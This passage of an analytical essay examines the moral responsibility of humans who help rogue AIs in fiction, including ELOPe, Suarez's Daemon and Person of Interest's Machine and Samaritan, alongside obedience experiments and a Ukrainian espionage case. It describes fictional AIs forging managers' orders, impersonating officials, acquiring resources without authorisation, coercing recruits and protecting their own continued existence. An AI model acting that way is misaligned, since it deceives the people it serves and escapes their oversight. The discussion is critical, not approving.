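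Later studies have tested related questions, though none is an exact replication. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, ran six experiments with 1,642 people and found the same preference for humans when the advice was good. In the first, participants imagined that a supervisor recommended 416 hours of volunteering a year. On average, they moved 67 percent of the way from their own plan to the recommendation if the supervisor was human, and 34 percent if it was an algorithm. Someone who had planned 100 hours would end up at about 312 with a human supervisor and 207 with an algorithm. The difference was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI, but a second experiment about walking for charity found a similar gap.

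Xu and colleagues think that people comply less with an AI because they worry less about what it thinks of them. If they are right, the resistance that Lanz and colleagues found may arise because employees care less about pleasing a machine, whether it asks for something good or bad, and may have little to do with conscience.

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, found almost no gap. They gave each of 977 Americans 20 coins worth ten cents apiece, which disappeared at one per second until the participant pressed a button. The rule was to wait for a sign to change, which took 12 seconds and cost each participant $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt nobody. When participants believed that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 percent followed it, compared with 63.9 percent when they believed that another person had. This does not contradict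 the earlier experiments, because the rule was pointless rather than unethical and neither source was the participants' boss.

| Study | Participants | What the AI or human asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues | 1,701 | Something unethical | People followed the AI less |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,642 | Something good | People followed the AI less |
| Suri and colleagues | 977 | Something pointless and costly | No difference |

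ELOPe gains more from making its orders look harmless than from making them look human. The first result doesn't explain its disguise well, because participants knew that the instruction was unethical, while ELOPe's orders mostly look like routine business. People also don't always obey a plainly bad order that carries a human name. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in experiments on cheating for money, people fully obeyed blatantly dishonest instructions only about 25 to 40 percent of the time.

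Avogadro's employees probably obey the forged messages more because of the supposed sender's rank than because they think the sender is human. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which people followed harmful orders just as readily from a woman as from a man, apparently because both had the same professional standing. An e-mail program has no standing at Avogadro, so if it asked for 5,000 servers in its own name, the staff could refuse without any prejudice against AI. The request would also expose what Ryan had done.

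An even simpler explanation for the disguise is that Ryan built ELOPe to improve messages that other people send, so everything it writes already has a human name on it. It could impersonate managers without working out that employees prefer human bosses.

### Why nobody stops it sooner

A skeptical reader might find each forged message plausible and still doubt the plot as a whole. Avogadro has accountants, inventories and thousands of employees who talk to each other, and every forged order creates another chance for someone to thank a manager for a decision the manager never made. If each order had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of exposing ELOPe in this way, a hundred orders would have an 87 percent chance.

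Gene Keyes, an employee in Hertling's novel who distrusts computers and works among piles of printouts, notices one discrepancy after another and takes the evidence to senior management. ELOPe, which can rewrite e-mails, cannot alter his printouts. Keyes is alone in the building because the company has closed for a two-week holiday, so there are few of the casual conversations between colleagues that would normally expose ELOPe. Anyone who investigates by computer risks being locked out or sent on a false errand, and people who benefit from the forged messages have little reason to complain.

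Scott Howitt, who reviewed the novel for a security company's blog, writes that it "gets the cybersecurity details right" (*Cyber Canon Book Review*, 2019). The timing is less convincing, since the plot relies on an empty building, and a few phone calls between managers could have ended it early. ELOPe also has to keep deceiving a whole company, which is much harder than fooling one finance employee for a week.

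Still, a forger does not have to avoid notice forever. Arup discovered the fraud after the last transfer, and Oregon got its money back because a bank could recall the wire. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze 58 percent of the money in the cases it took up, across all types of fraud. Avogadro's managers cannot take weapons back from an armed machine as easily. By the time Keyes brings them his printouts, they have to decide how to fight a program that can read their email.

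## Recruitment by game in Daemon and Freedom™

Most recruits in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) and its sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), know that they are working for a computer program, and many enjoy it, whereas Avogadro's employees serve a machine without knowing it. Suarez, who designed database systems for companies, wrote the two books as one story of 1,135 pages. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he says that he published the first half himself after failing to find an agent, and that readers passed it along until it reached Silicon Valley.

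### How the Daemon works

Matthew Sobol, the chief technology officer of a computer game company, dies of brain cancer at 34. Before his death, he hid programs on computers across the internet, and one of them monitors the news for his obituary. When the obituary appears, tens of millions of dollars leave his bank accounts, and traps kill two programmers who had unknowingly helped to build the system.

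In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts at set times or when certain events occur. P2P Foundation's *Daemon* reprints an interview in which Suarez calls his version "a logic tree", a branching set of conditions and responses. The program starts with three goals: to get into company networks, to gain human followers and to manage what those followers do. It sets a task, offers a reward or makes a threat, and then searches public news feeds for signs that the task is done. It could confirm a murder by finding a report of the death. It never understands the events it tracks, so it depends on people to notice whatever the news leaves out.

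The Daemon gets most of its money from companies. It infects their computers and recruits insiders, who are easy to find after years of layoffs and benefit cuts. In a video, Sobol then tells the executives that his program controls their systems and will erase all their data if they contact the authorities. Companies that comply give the Daemon a small percentage of their revenue and otherwise carry on as before, according to *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), a review on the blog of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Sobol also promises them the customers of any competitor that resists. The executives have a weaker excuse than the leaders in *Colossus* because they are saving a business rather than a city and may profit from giving in.

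Sobol's plan seems unlikely to work the first time. Fourmilab points out that companies test online games extensively before release, while the plan has never had a full trial. Suarez agrees that such a system would make errors. He wrote scenes in which the Daemon failed or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop, but cut them because they distracted from the story. The published books therefore make the recruiting look more reliable than he thinks it would be.

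### From player to operative

The Daemon finds candidates through consumer data, social networks and Sobol's own online games, which contain secret entrances for players with the right skills and personality. According to the TV Tropes page on *Daemon*, Sobol hides messages by arranging ordinary objects in a game scene so that only a player standing in the right place can read the message.

A large online game is a sensible place for the Daemon to look for operatives, who knowingly carry out tasks for it over time. The best players already know how to organize strangers in many countries, judge an opponent's weaknesses and plan an attack. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a January 2014 battle in *Eve Online*, in which more than 5,000 players took part and destroyed ships worth over $200,000 in real money.

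Special missions in the game then test the candidates. A computer can interrogate those who don't play. Screening gives the Daemon the same advantage that Nathan gained by searching for Caleb, but on a much larger scale. As a hypothetical example, if only one player in 10,000 had both the skill and the willingness, a game with five million players would still contain 500 such people, and the Daemon could ignore everyone else.

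New recruits get small, separate tasks. A machinist receives a plan file and makes the part it describes, perhaps without learning that the part belongs to a driverless car built to run people over. Sobol used the same method while he was alive, dividing the programming among developers who didn't know what they were building. Hibbert's review of both novels, *Daemon & Freedom* (2012), calls the recruits' willingness to take on unexplained work "disquieting". Some assume on thin evidence that the network shares their values, while others need a job or somewhere to belong and ignore their doubts. Hibbert finds it plausible that many people would go along with an AI that had already got so far.

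Completed tasks earn credits and raise a member's level, up to 200. Members wear glasses that display each person's level and reputation above their head, and higher levels unlock better equipment, including riderless motorcycles armed with swords and a ring that hides its wearer from cameras. A private network called the Darknet connects the members. Some of them call outsiders NPCs, or non-player characters, the scripted figures that fill the background of a game. The joke is ugly in a group that kills people, because it is easier to harm someone you see as a background character.

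The Daemon can also punish people by ruining their credit ratings or changing their criminal records, and Suarez says it will kill members who try to wreck the system. So a recruit may join freely and later find it dangerous to leave.

### Four recruits

Brian Gragg, an identity thief, has already let a criminal partner die in his place when he finds a hidden level in one of Sobol's games. It leads him to a remote building, where he must break into a computer network or die. He succeeds and becomes the Daemon's first operative, under the name Loki. He eagerly uses the power the Daemon offers him. He infiltrates the government task force that is hunting the Daemon, and when its staff discover him, he sets off an attack that kills most of them. He is a principal in these killings because he carries them out himself. The entrance test was coercive, but he shows no sign of wanting to leave afterward.

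Charles Mosely is in prison for murder when the Daemon changes his records, first to move him to a minimum-security prison and then to release him. When he hesitates, it warns him that it can send him back, perhaps with records that label him a child molester. He asks only that the Daemon find and protect his missing son Ray, and it places the boy with operatives who raise him well. Mosely executes criminals for the Daemon and joins a worldwide massacre of spammers.

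Mosely faces a real threat of prison on a false charge, but that is a poor excuse for repeated killing. His concern for Ray is more sympathetic, and it also makes him easier to control, because the people raising the boy take orders from the Daemon. If the Daemon threatened Ray, Mosely would be in nearly the same position as the courier whose child is a hostage. Since it hasn't, Ray gives him only a father's gratitude as a reason to obey, which doesn't excuse murder either.

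Anji Anderson is a television reporter whose employers gave her trivial stories because of her looks and then fired her. The Daemon offers her the career she wanted. It supplies her with stories that serve its interests, and she helps convince the public that Pete Sebeck, a police detective, invented the Daemon as a hoax. She kills nobody, but her reporting helps put Sebeck on death row for crimes he didn't commit. Unlike an ordinary viewer, she has a duty to check the story, because she knows that her source has an interest in it.

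Sebeck is the first detective to investigate the programmers' deaths. The Daemon frames him and his mistress for tricking the dying Sobol and planning to profit from a fall in the company's shares. At this stage he is only a victim, because he does nothing for the Daemon. After his execution he wakes to learn that the program faked his death and that his task is to prove that humanity deserves its freedom. The publisher, Penguin Random House, calls him the Daemon's "most powerful, though reluctant, operative". He is legally dead and separated from his family, so he seems to have little choice.

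By then, some people in the government know that Sebeck is innocent. They let the execution go ahead, partly to maintain the story that the Daemon is a hoax and partly to stop it from destroying infected companies' data. They are collaborators too, since the story keeps the public from looking for the Daemon, and they are much more to blame than Sebeck.

| Person | Offer or threat | What they know | What they do | Verdict |
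|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gragg | Power, after a deadly test | That he serves Sobol's program | Massacres the task force | A principal in murder |
| Mosely | Release, a threat of prison, his son's safety | That he is killing for a program | Executes criminals and spammers | A principal in murder, with slight mitigation |
| Anderson | A serious career | That the Daemon has an interest in her stories | Helps to frame Sebeck | Complicit |
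| Sebeck | A new life in place of the one it took | Little at first | Travels for the Daemon and later fights for it | Largely excused for starting, less so for staying |
| Officials | The loss of companies' data | That Sebeck is innocent | Let his execution proceed | Gravely complicit |

### What points add to pay

Fourmilab describes the Daemon as a game engine that rewards people with real money, power and prestige, and asks whether there would be any shortage of volunteers. There probably would not be, but money alone would attract plenty of them. The game's levels determine who gets the equipment and help strangers judge whom to trust, and they may also change what a recruit wants.

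Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how a simple score can take the place of a person's own richer aims. Value capture happens under three conditions:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simpler version of those values, such as a number.
3. The simple version, unchanged, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

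Nguyen's opening example is a couple on a long European vacation who skipped the opera and canceled dinners with a friend because they had not walked enough steps for their Fitbits. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. In another case, from research on American law schools, applicants often asked what kind of lawyer they wanted to be and which school suited that aim, until *US News* published its rankings. Most then just tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

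A person can use a score without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps to get healthier is not captured if she stops when her knees hurt, but she is if she keeps walking through the pain. A person can also describe their values as they always have but judge success by the score. Nguyen calls this application capture, and gives the example of a scholar who says she wants wisdom but judges each of her articles by its citation count.

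The theory suggests that the Daemon's levels may draw recruits' attention away from the purpose of their tasks. A hypothetical machinist who earns $500 for a steel bracket may compare the money with the risk and ask what the bracket is for. If he is also 40 points short of the next level, he may start each evening by asking how to get those points and never ask about the bracket's purpose. In the interview with Frank Rieger that P2P Foundation reprints, Suarez says people change their behavior to improve their credit scores in much the same way that players try to reach higher levels.

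The theory fits some of the main recruits better than others. Gragg seems to have had few rich values to lose, and Mosely cares far more about his son than about his rank. Anderson is a better example of application capture if she still thinks of her work as serious journalism while the Daemon decides which stories count. The theory may best fit the ordinary people who join later to help their communities and then find a number floating above their heads.

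Value capture can happen without deception, and Nguyen stresses that people often consent to it because they want the motivation. He compares this to clicking "agree" on a software license, which leaves users technically responsible for terms they had no part in writing. A captured machinist is therefore still to blame for ignoring warning signs, though the score makes them easier to ignore. But Nguyen's examples are about exercise, education and careers, so they do not show that points can lead an otherwise decent person to build weapons.

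Two later television series distinguish between money and points as motives. In the third season of *Westworld* (2020), an app called Rico offers criminal jobs, and The Daily Dot notes that the more serious crimes pay more. Rico has the statistics and profiles of a video game, but Caleb Nichols, a construction worker, uses it mainly because his wages don't cover his mother's hospital bills. He robs cash machines and delivers packages but refuses "personals", the jobs that involve assault or murder. As long as he keeps to that limit, he is using the app for his own ends. Bustle quotes the series' co-creator Jonathan Nolan calling Rico "an obvious parody of our algorithmic gig economy".

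The Spool explains that Incite, the company behind the AI that steers this society, set up the app so that people who did not fit its predictions would kill each other. Caleb killed his friend Francis after learning that the app was paying each of them to kill the other, and Incite then wiped Caleb's memory. In that case, money was enough to set two friends against each other, and the game-like design seems to have added little.

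In *Mrs. Davis* (2023), an AI that almost everyone uses rewards helpful acts with "wings", which other users can see. Some people agree to die on a set date to earn them, including Wiley, who publicly leads a resistance group and keeps his agreement secret. The date turns out to be a trick meant to make people value their lives, and he survives. Sister Simone, the nun at the center of the series, doesn't want wings. She agrees to find and destroy the Holy Grail because the AI promises to shut itself down in return. Wiley and many others act for status without any pay, but Simone needs a reward chosen for her. Because the series is a comedy, it is better suited to satirizing the appeal of visible status than to showing how strong that appeal is.

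### The quest game in Kharkiv

In December 2024, Ukrainian authorities announced a real case of recruitment in the form of a game. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police detain minors in Kharkiv who spied for FSB*, two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds were working for the FSB, Russia's security service, and operated separately to hide what they were doing. Under the "rules" of a quest game, the teenagers went to map coordinates they had received, took photographs and videos, wrote a short description of the area, and sent everything to a handler through anonymous chats. The agency says Russia used the information for air strikes on Kharkiv.

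The Ukrainians caught the teenagers photographing air defense sites near the city. Investigators also found an order to burn transformers that trains needed to carry troops toward the eastern front. The agency identified the handler as a police officer in Russia's Krasnodar region. It accused one group's organizer of sabotage under martial law and said the suspect could face life in prison.

The case closely resembles the early stages of recruitment in the novels. Each errand is small, the groups don't work together, and a game gives people an innocent reason to visit a strange place and photograph it. The handler's job, as the agency describes it, was mostly to send coordinates and collect the replies, which a program could easily have done. But the official account includes no points, levels or special equipment, so it isn't evidence that a score changes what people want.

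It also leaves out what the teenagers believed. A 15-year-old might photograph a street corner without suspecting anything, but in a city under bombardment the significance of an air defense site would be hard to miss, and nobody could mistake burning a transformer for a harmless game. Their age lowers their responsibility but perhaps doesn't remove it. The account comes from one side in a war, and The Record's *Ukraine uncovers Russian spy network recruiting teens for espionage* treats the accusations as allegations.

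Another case from the same month suggests that the game may not have been necessary. On December 8 and 9, two 15-year-olds, a boy and a girl, set off explosives near two police stations in Kharkiv, injuring nobody. The Security Service of Ukraine says Russian recruiters found them on Telegram channels where they were looking for "easy" money, as recruiters have found many other paid saboteurs. The two did something more dangerous than taking photographs, apparently without any game. The announcements don't include how many teenagers refused each kind of offer, which one would need to know to judge whether the quest made a difference.

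### Liberation or a recruiter's story

In *Freedom™* the Darknet grows from thousands of misfits to millions of fairly ordinary people, who turn to building self-sufficient towns with their own workshops, farms and wind turbines. Jenna Fossen, a farmer's daughter in Iowa, recruits her father by promising that the network's legal protection will end a seed company's lawsuit against him. Members rate one another, and leaders who abuse their power can lose it.

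Suarez planned this reversal. He told Time that he wanted readers to see the Daemon first as a horrible villain, and then to wonder whether other villains were running civilization off a cliff while this one was not. He asked, "Does that make it good?" but did not answer. When some readers asked whether they should try it, he told them to slow down because "This is not a how-to manual." He also said he was mindful that a utopia can quickly become a dystopia.

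Loki defends the Daemon more simply, telling Natalie Philips, the government codebreaker who led the task force, that members don't obey it like automatons and that its network is "just a reflection of the people in it". In *A New Hegemonic Hope*, Giguère (2013) bases a reading of the novels partly on this remark. He compares the Daemon to the guiding spirits of ancient philosophy, which accompany a person's thinking but are neither the person nor a god. In his reading, the Daemon pushes people who have lost out under global capitalism to use their own creativity to make a fairer society. Giguère asks whether this motivation guides people or seduces them into giving up their free will, but he thinks the novels undermine the assumptions behind such questions.

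He seems too quick to let the question go. Loki's claim is much more accurate about the late network than the early one. By the end, members set many of the tasks themselves, and according to Suarez the Daemon measures success by their votes. What happens to Loki is the best evidence. When he attacks an enemy base and slaughters civilians along with soldiers, other members give him many bad ratings. A digital figure that members have modeled on Roy Merritt, a dead FBI agent they admire, then appears and tries to talk him into stopping. When he refuses, it cuts his level from 56 to 10. Loki collapses, though it is unclear whether he misses the rank or the weapons that came with it.

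Sobol's program selected the early network's members, and many of them didn't mind killing. Even the later votes come from a biased group, because outsiders have no say and members who try to wreck the system risk death. Approval by nine in ten members would be little evidence of what everyone else wants. Loki is also a biased witness, since he is a high-ranking member trying to win over the woman whose colleagues he killed.

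Other readers disagree about whether the good towns redeem the killings. Kevin Carson, in a sympathetic review on P2P Foundation, sees the Daemon's violence as helping to bring about a better society and quotes a character who says, "Sobol was willing to be our villain to force necessary change." The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Suarez, Daniel* instead describes a program that treats humans as disposable and carries out its dead creator's revenge on the species. That description fits the first book much better than the second. Hibbert rejects the premise that malevolent people control much of the economy and will go to extreme lengths to keep their influence.

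An image of Sobol argues that, without the Daemon, capitalism would collapse and billions would die. If this were certain, killing thousands of spammers and dozens of financiers might be the lesser evil, provided those deaths were necessary to prevent the collapse. But the main evidence for this prediction comes from Sobol, and it is hard to see how killing spammers would help. Suarez also makes the choice easier by giving the Daemon monstrous enemies who plan to kill everyone in the Darknet's towns. A reader can prefer the Daemon to these enemies without having compared it with an ordinary democracy.

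In *Daemon*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Suarez (2008) warns that automated programs, or bots, could let a few people run humanity while everyone else loses the ability to make decisions that matter. He proposes a new encrypted network with democratic values built in, open only to users who can prove they are human, with a few "tame bots" to help. In the novels, by contrast, an untamed bot, the Daemon, builds the network and chooses its first members. The talk therefore gives some support to the towns but very little to the way the Daemon creates them.

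The Daemon's story of liberation is true for some recruits but only a recruiting pitch for others. Jenna has good reasons to join a town that protects its farmers, provided she does not help with the killings. Loki and Mosely committed murder before any such towns existed, so her reasons cannot justify what they did.

### Whether a dead man's program is a rogue AI

TV Tropes insists that the Daemon is not an AI because it is a network of expert systems (programs that apply stored rules) with a fixed set of actions. Suarez calls it narrow AI, software that does limited tasks without general intelligence. The Daemon can be a rogue AI under either description, because a rogue AI need not be conscious or clever.

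A better objection to calling the Daemon rogue is that it does exactly what its maker, Sobol, wanted. On this view it is a weapon he set to act after his death, and the operatives are his accomplices. The machines in *Alien* raise a similar problem, since a machine that obeys its owner is not rogue. But Sobol never had the right to control everything he used. The Daemon runs on other people's computers without their consent, takes their money and kills people he had no authority to kill. After his death, the authorities who should be able to stop it cannot.

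In the 2008 talk, Suarez describes a worst case in which the only person who knows a company bot's password dies, leaving the bot to run on its own. Sobol deliberately leaves the Daemon to run after his death. He can be the guilty principal and the Daemon can still be rogue, just as Ryan is guilty of starting ELOPe even though he loses control of it. The operatives differ from a gangster's driver, who can at least hope that the gangster will change his mind, because no one can bargain with Sobol, correct him or persuade him that he was wrong.

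The Daemon becomes harder to call rogue as its members take over. Suarez says that once it has millions of followers, it is no longer the system Sobol designed, because people have added so many of their own tasks and rules. It then resembles a political movement with unusually capable software. Its members share responsibility, much as Kutz's bomber crews do, and have less excuse to blame a machine.

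At the end of *Freedom™*, an image of Sobol offers to give up the Daemon's power, and Sebeck decides that it should continue. His decision might have made the Daemon legitimate if humanity had chosen him to answer, but the Daemon chose him, after framing him for murder and cutting him off from his family. Soon after answering, he receives a message of forgiveness from his son.

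## Operatives of rival AIs in Person of Interest

The Daemon's recruits serve a single machine, but in the American series *Person of Interest* (CBS, 2011–2016), two AIs compete for human helpers, who do similar work for each.

### The two machines

Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds the first AI for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The AI, called the Machine, predicts violence from camera footage, phone calls and e-mail. The government receives the Social Security numbers of people connected with terrorism. Finch uses a back door to get the numbers connected with ordinary murders, which the government ignores, and hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to prevent those murders.

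The second AI, Samaritan, comes from a rival project that the government shut down in 2005. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, steals the code and finishes the work. Its director, a former British spy named John Greer, brings Samaritan fully online at the end of the third season. Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina* quotes an exchange in which Samaritan asks Greer for his commands and he replies that it should give the commands.

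The idea of a second AI owes something to *Colossus*. In an early 2014 Gizmodo interview, *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, series creator Jonathan Nolan was glad that readers had recognized the 1970 film as an important inspiration. He said the voice of Colossus can be heard in an elevator scene in the third season. He compared the story to the nuclear arms race, in which the American bomb led other countries to build their own, and said that he and fellow producer Greg Plageman "couldn't resist the possibility of a second Machine."

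The AIs in *Person of Interest* fight each other in secret, so they need willing helpers. In Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet*, Nolan describes the AIs as "both manipulating small teams of loyalist humans, to do their bidding," which includes Finch's team, the heroes of the series. Nolan did not trace these operatives to the Colossus film, and they have little in common with its characters, because Colossus rules openly by threat and mostly needs hostages.

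### A number or an order

The Machine usually gives Finch's team only a Social Security number, sent by payphone in a code based on library books. The number may belong to a victim or a culprit, and the team must find out which and decide what to do. When Samaritan displays a threat, it shows the person's location and recommends a course of action, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*. Each operative has an asset number and a command.

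| | The Machine's team | Samaritan's operatives |
|---|---|---|
| What they are told | Usually a number, with no reason | A target and what to do about it |
| How they join | Finch hires Reese, Reese blackmails a corrupt detective, and the hacker Root seeks out the Machine | Through Decima, for money or by solving puzzles |
| Whether they can refuse | Finch does, and the Machine still protects him | Some have a little room to improvise |
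| Whether they can leave | Finch quits, and the Machine coaxes him back with hidden messages | Doubtful |

Samaritan treats its operatives as replaceable. In the finale it fires a cruise missile at a building in New York to protect its last copy and kills several of its own agents. Prime Video's *Person of Interest* mentions that a new recruit has second thoughts in the last season. The recruit is presumably Jeff Blackwell, a former convict, who stays on and kills Root two episodes later.

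The contrast between the two sides is not absolute. TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey* lists the detective, Lionel Fusco, as a blackmail victim, so the heroes also use coercion. The Machine sometimes gives direct orders too. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024) describes the episode "God Mode", in which the Machine directs Root and Reese by phone with cues as short as "3 o'clock".

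The Machine also uses people who don't know what their work is for. Finch, afraid of what it might become, made it erase its memory every midnight, so it set up a company whose employees typed the memories back in, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*. Later it impersonated a government official to confirm the order that moved it into the electrical grid. Workers at another of its companies maintained the equipment and were forbidden to look inside the boxes. One of them looked inside and disappeared. ELOPe similarly gets its servers through forged authority and employees who don't ask questions.

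### Root and Greer, the believers

Root is a hacker who kidnaps Finch to get closer to the Machine. It eventually chooses her as its "analog interface", the person through whom it speaks. She serves it without asking for pay or being threatened, because she thinks it is a higher kind of mind and that serving it gives her life a purpose.

Root believes in the Machine itself, whereas Finch and Reese value it because it helps them save people. She will steal a jet or break into a data center when it tells her to and learn the reason later, if at all. This makes her extremely useful, but her conduct can only be as good as the Machine's.

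Greer's belief comes from a betrayal shown in flashbacks to 1973. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, he discovers that his superior in British intelligence works for the Soviets, shoots him, and concludes that patriotism is an illusion and loyalty is for sale. Nolan adds in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show* that Greer grew up during the Blitz, spent his life opposing fascism and decided that "humans make terrible rulers."

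Even if Greer is right about humans, Samaritan would not necessarily rule better. His solution also depends on the corruption he complains of. Decima buys a congressman with stock tips, and Samaritan pays a prisoner $50,000 to murder another inmate.

Greer cannot plead ignorance of what Samaritan later does, because he handed over control without asking for any limits. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, he fully shares the wrongdoer's purpose, since he agreed in advance to whatever it turned out to be. He also cannot be deterred. Near the end of the series, he locks himself in a room with Finch while Samaritan removes the air, because only Finch can release a virus against Samaritan. Greer suffocates, but the Machine gets Finch out.

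### Claire Mahoney, recruited by puzzle

Claire Mahoney is a gifted student who once beat three chess computers at once. After her parents die in a road accident, she becomes obsessed with an online puzzle marked with a nautilus shell. In the episode "Nautilus" (2014), its clues lead her around New York and into the network of a private military company, whose gunmen then hunt her. Finch guesses that the AI Samaritan is behind the game and warns her to find her own discipline rather than accept someone else's. She continues to the last clue, where a sniper kills her pursuers and she receives the message "I will protect you now" on a phone.

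The puzzles select for skill, as the Daemon's games do, but Samaritan's offer of protection may matter more than the challenge. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* review of "Nautilus" argues that Claire, much like the members of Finch's team, is lost and looking for a purpose, and that she could have joined them if they had reached her first. Reese was homeless when Finch found him. Both sides therefore recruit people at their lowest point, though Samaritan also arranged the danger it rescued Claire from.

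When she wins, Claire does not know that her protector is an AI, so she is not yet to blame for much beyond the hacking. She is more to blame when she returns in "Q&A" (2015) and pretends to be fleeing Samaritan. One of its snipers shoots her in the shoulder to make the story convincing. Person of Interest Wiki's *Claire Mahoney* says she then takes Finch at gunpoint to a charter school that Samaritan supports, and tells him about its work on education and on shortages of food and water. Her orders were to bring him in, but she wants him to choose to join. When he refuses, she reluctantly tells armed agents to take him away.

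Claire thinks for herself more than most operatives, and some of the good she describes may be real. But she has learned that her employer will have her shot to make a cover story more convincing. After Root rescues Finch, Claire tells Greer that the sniper was supposed to miss. He replies that if she had died, it would have been for a good cause. She appears to accept this, which suggests that mistreatment does not easily change a believer's mind. Her grief makes her decision to join easier to forgive than her decision to stay.

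### Control and the officials

The head of the government's secret program, known only as Control, helps the AIs in the name of security. When a group of radicals puts her on trial in the third-season finale, she says she was in the Pentagon on September 11 and "carried out the wounded". She thinks preventing another attack justifies tapping phones and reading e-mail. Her teams also kill suspects without trial, and according to TV Tropes, most of their members don't know that a computer picks the targets.

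Greer sells Samaritan to Senator Ross Garrison, who oversees the program, by promising more control than the Machine allows. Finch had sealed the Machine so that officials could receive its numbers but not direct it. Greer says Samaritan "not only listens but obeys". He offers a 24-hour trial in New York to find one terrorist. Samaritan finds several dozen terrorists within four hours, but Greer has also secretly told it to look for Finch.

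The test shows that Samaritan can find people, but not that it obeys Garrison, because he never gives it an order that it or Greer would want to refuse. Garrison still hesitates to grant permanent access until Decima bombs the building where the radicals held their trial and frames them for it. The deception reduces his blame, but he had good reason to ask who would control the system after the emergency.

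Control stays on as the official head of a program that Decima runs. Her teams now hunt Decima's enemies, believing they are threats to the country. When she becomes suspicious and investigates, Samaritan's agents kidnap her and kill two of her subordinates as part of a purge called the Correction. She was deceived about whom she served, which excuses her for helping Samaritan gain power. It is a weaker excuse for the killings, because long before Samaritan existed she had accepted killing people whom a computer identified as threats.

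### Vigilance, the resistance that helps its enemy

The radicals who put Control on trial belong to Vigilance, a violent group opposed to surveillance. Its leader, Peter Collier, joined in 2010 after strangers kidnapped him and left him in a storage container with a computer. An unknown person messaged him on it, mentioned what surveillance had done to his brother, and offered him a new name and a cause. Later messages urged him to do more, and by 2013 he had executed an undercover FBI agent.

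The unknown person was Greer. Vigilance's leaks discredit the government's program and make officials cut their link to the Machine, which clears the way for a replacement. The group's terrorism then gives them a reason to buy one. Collier thinks he is broadcasting the trial to the world, but Decima has diverted the signal to a single viewer. Greer explains this to him and has him shot. Police kill other Vigilance members whom Samaritan has identified.

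Collier is a collaborator, since hardly anyone does more to bring Samaritan to power, but he is not complicit in its rise. Unlike the saboteurs in *Colossus*, who also helped the machine they were fighting, he ignored a large warning sign. A stranger who could find him, kidnap him and describe his brother's case had clearly been watching him, which should have made Collier doubt that the stranger opposed surveillance. Not knowing that he was helping Samaritan also doesn't excuse the murders he committed for Vigilance's own cause, including that of a defendant at the trial.

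### The congressman in "Death Benefit"

Before Samaritan comes online, the team has a chance to stop it. In "Death Benefit" (2014), the Machine sends the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee and speaks against government surveillance. Finch and Reese assume that Decima wants him dead, so they kidnap him to protect him. They learn that Decima's men were guarding him because he has agreed to rush through the legislation Samaritan needs in return for insider stock tips.

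Mark Watches (2017) reads the episode as being about complicity, because Decima could not access the government's feeds without inside help. McCourt helps willingly and for money, though he also says a private company will protect the country better than an untrustworthy government. Finch warns him how Decima could abuse the system, then offers to pay him to stop the bill. McCourt refuses the money, so by then he is acting at least partly from conviction.

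Reese realizes that the only people threatening McCourt are the team themselves, and concludes that the Machine wants them to kill him. He and Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin, argue for doing it. Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* quotes much of the debate, in which they make four points:

- One death would save many people.
- The Machine has been reliable, and the team saves lives only because they trust it.
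- The government has always killed people on the strength of the Machine's numbers, so Finch's work already depends on killing.
- Refusing to act has consequences too. The team once spared a corrupt policeman named Simmons, and he later killed their friend Joss Carter.

The first point is almost too strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Samaritan would kill 10,000 people and McCourt's death had a 1 percent chance of stopping it. Killing him would save 100 lives on average, and even a one in 5,000 chance would save two. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will kill whenever a trusted forecaster predicts a large enough disaster, so the case for killing McCourt depends almost entirely on whether the forecast deserves trust.

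Finch later testifies that the Machine stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives before he handed it over to the government. But detecting a bomb plot is very different from predicting what a law will lead to, and the team received only nine digits, without a forecast. An earlier scene shows how they normally treat dangerous people. Reese and Shaw knock out two drug dealers who plan to kill each other, then have them arrested.

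Reese's point about the government weakens Finch's position most. Finch says he never intended the Machine to cause deaths, but he gave it to officials who were hunting terrorists, and he could have guessed what they would do. Finch fairly replies that McCourt is "an opportunistic and corrupt pawn" and not a terrorist. Finch is still partly responsible for the earlier killings, but that doesn't justify killing McCourt.

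Finch could also have carried out his threat to report McCourt's insider trading, of which he had evidence. McCourt might then have lost his chairmanship without anyone dying, though perhaps not before the bill passed.

Finch refuses and says that if the Machine is asking them to commit murder, "that's a place I can't go." Reese draws his gun and goes in to McCourt, and a few minutes later the police storm the house and find the congressman alive. The wiki says Reese spared him, while The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* review describes the raid as interrupting an unfinished debate. McCourt then calls Garrison and promises to pass the legislation.

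Refusing to kill the congressman seems to lead to great harm. In the third-season finale, Root tells Finch and Reese that any chance of stopping Samaritan "ended when we didn't kill the congressman." Samaritan runs for about nineteen months. It has people shot and poisoned in the Correction, spreads a deadly virus, and sends the agents who kill Root. Reese dies destroying its last copy.

Her verdict is the best evidence that the Machine wanted McCourt dead, because she speaks for it, but she may overstate what his death would have achieved. McCourt's promise helps Greer get the 24-hour trial, but the permanent access comes after the bombing. Greer had planned for years and might have found another congressman. The Machine later tells Finch that Samaritan would have come into being even if the Machine had never existed.

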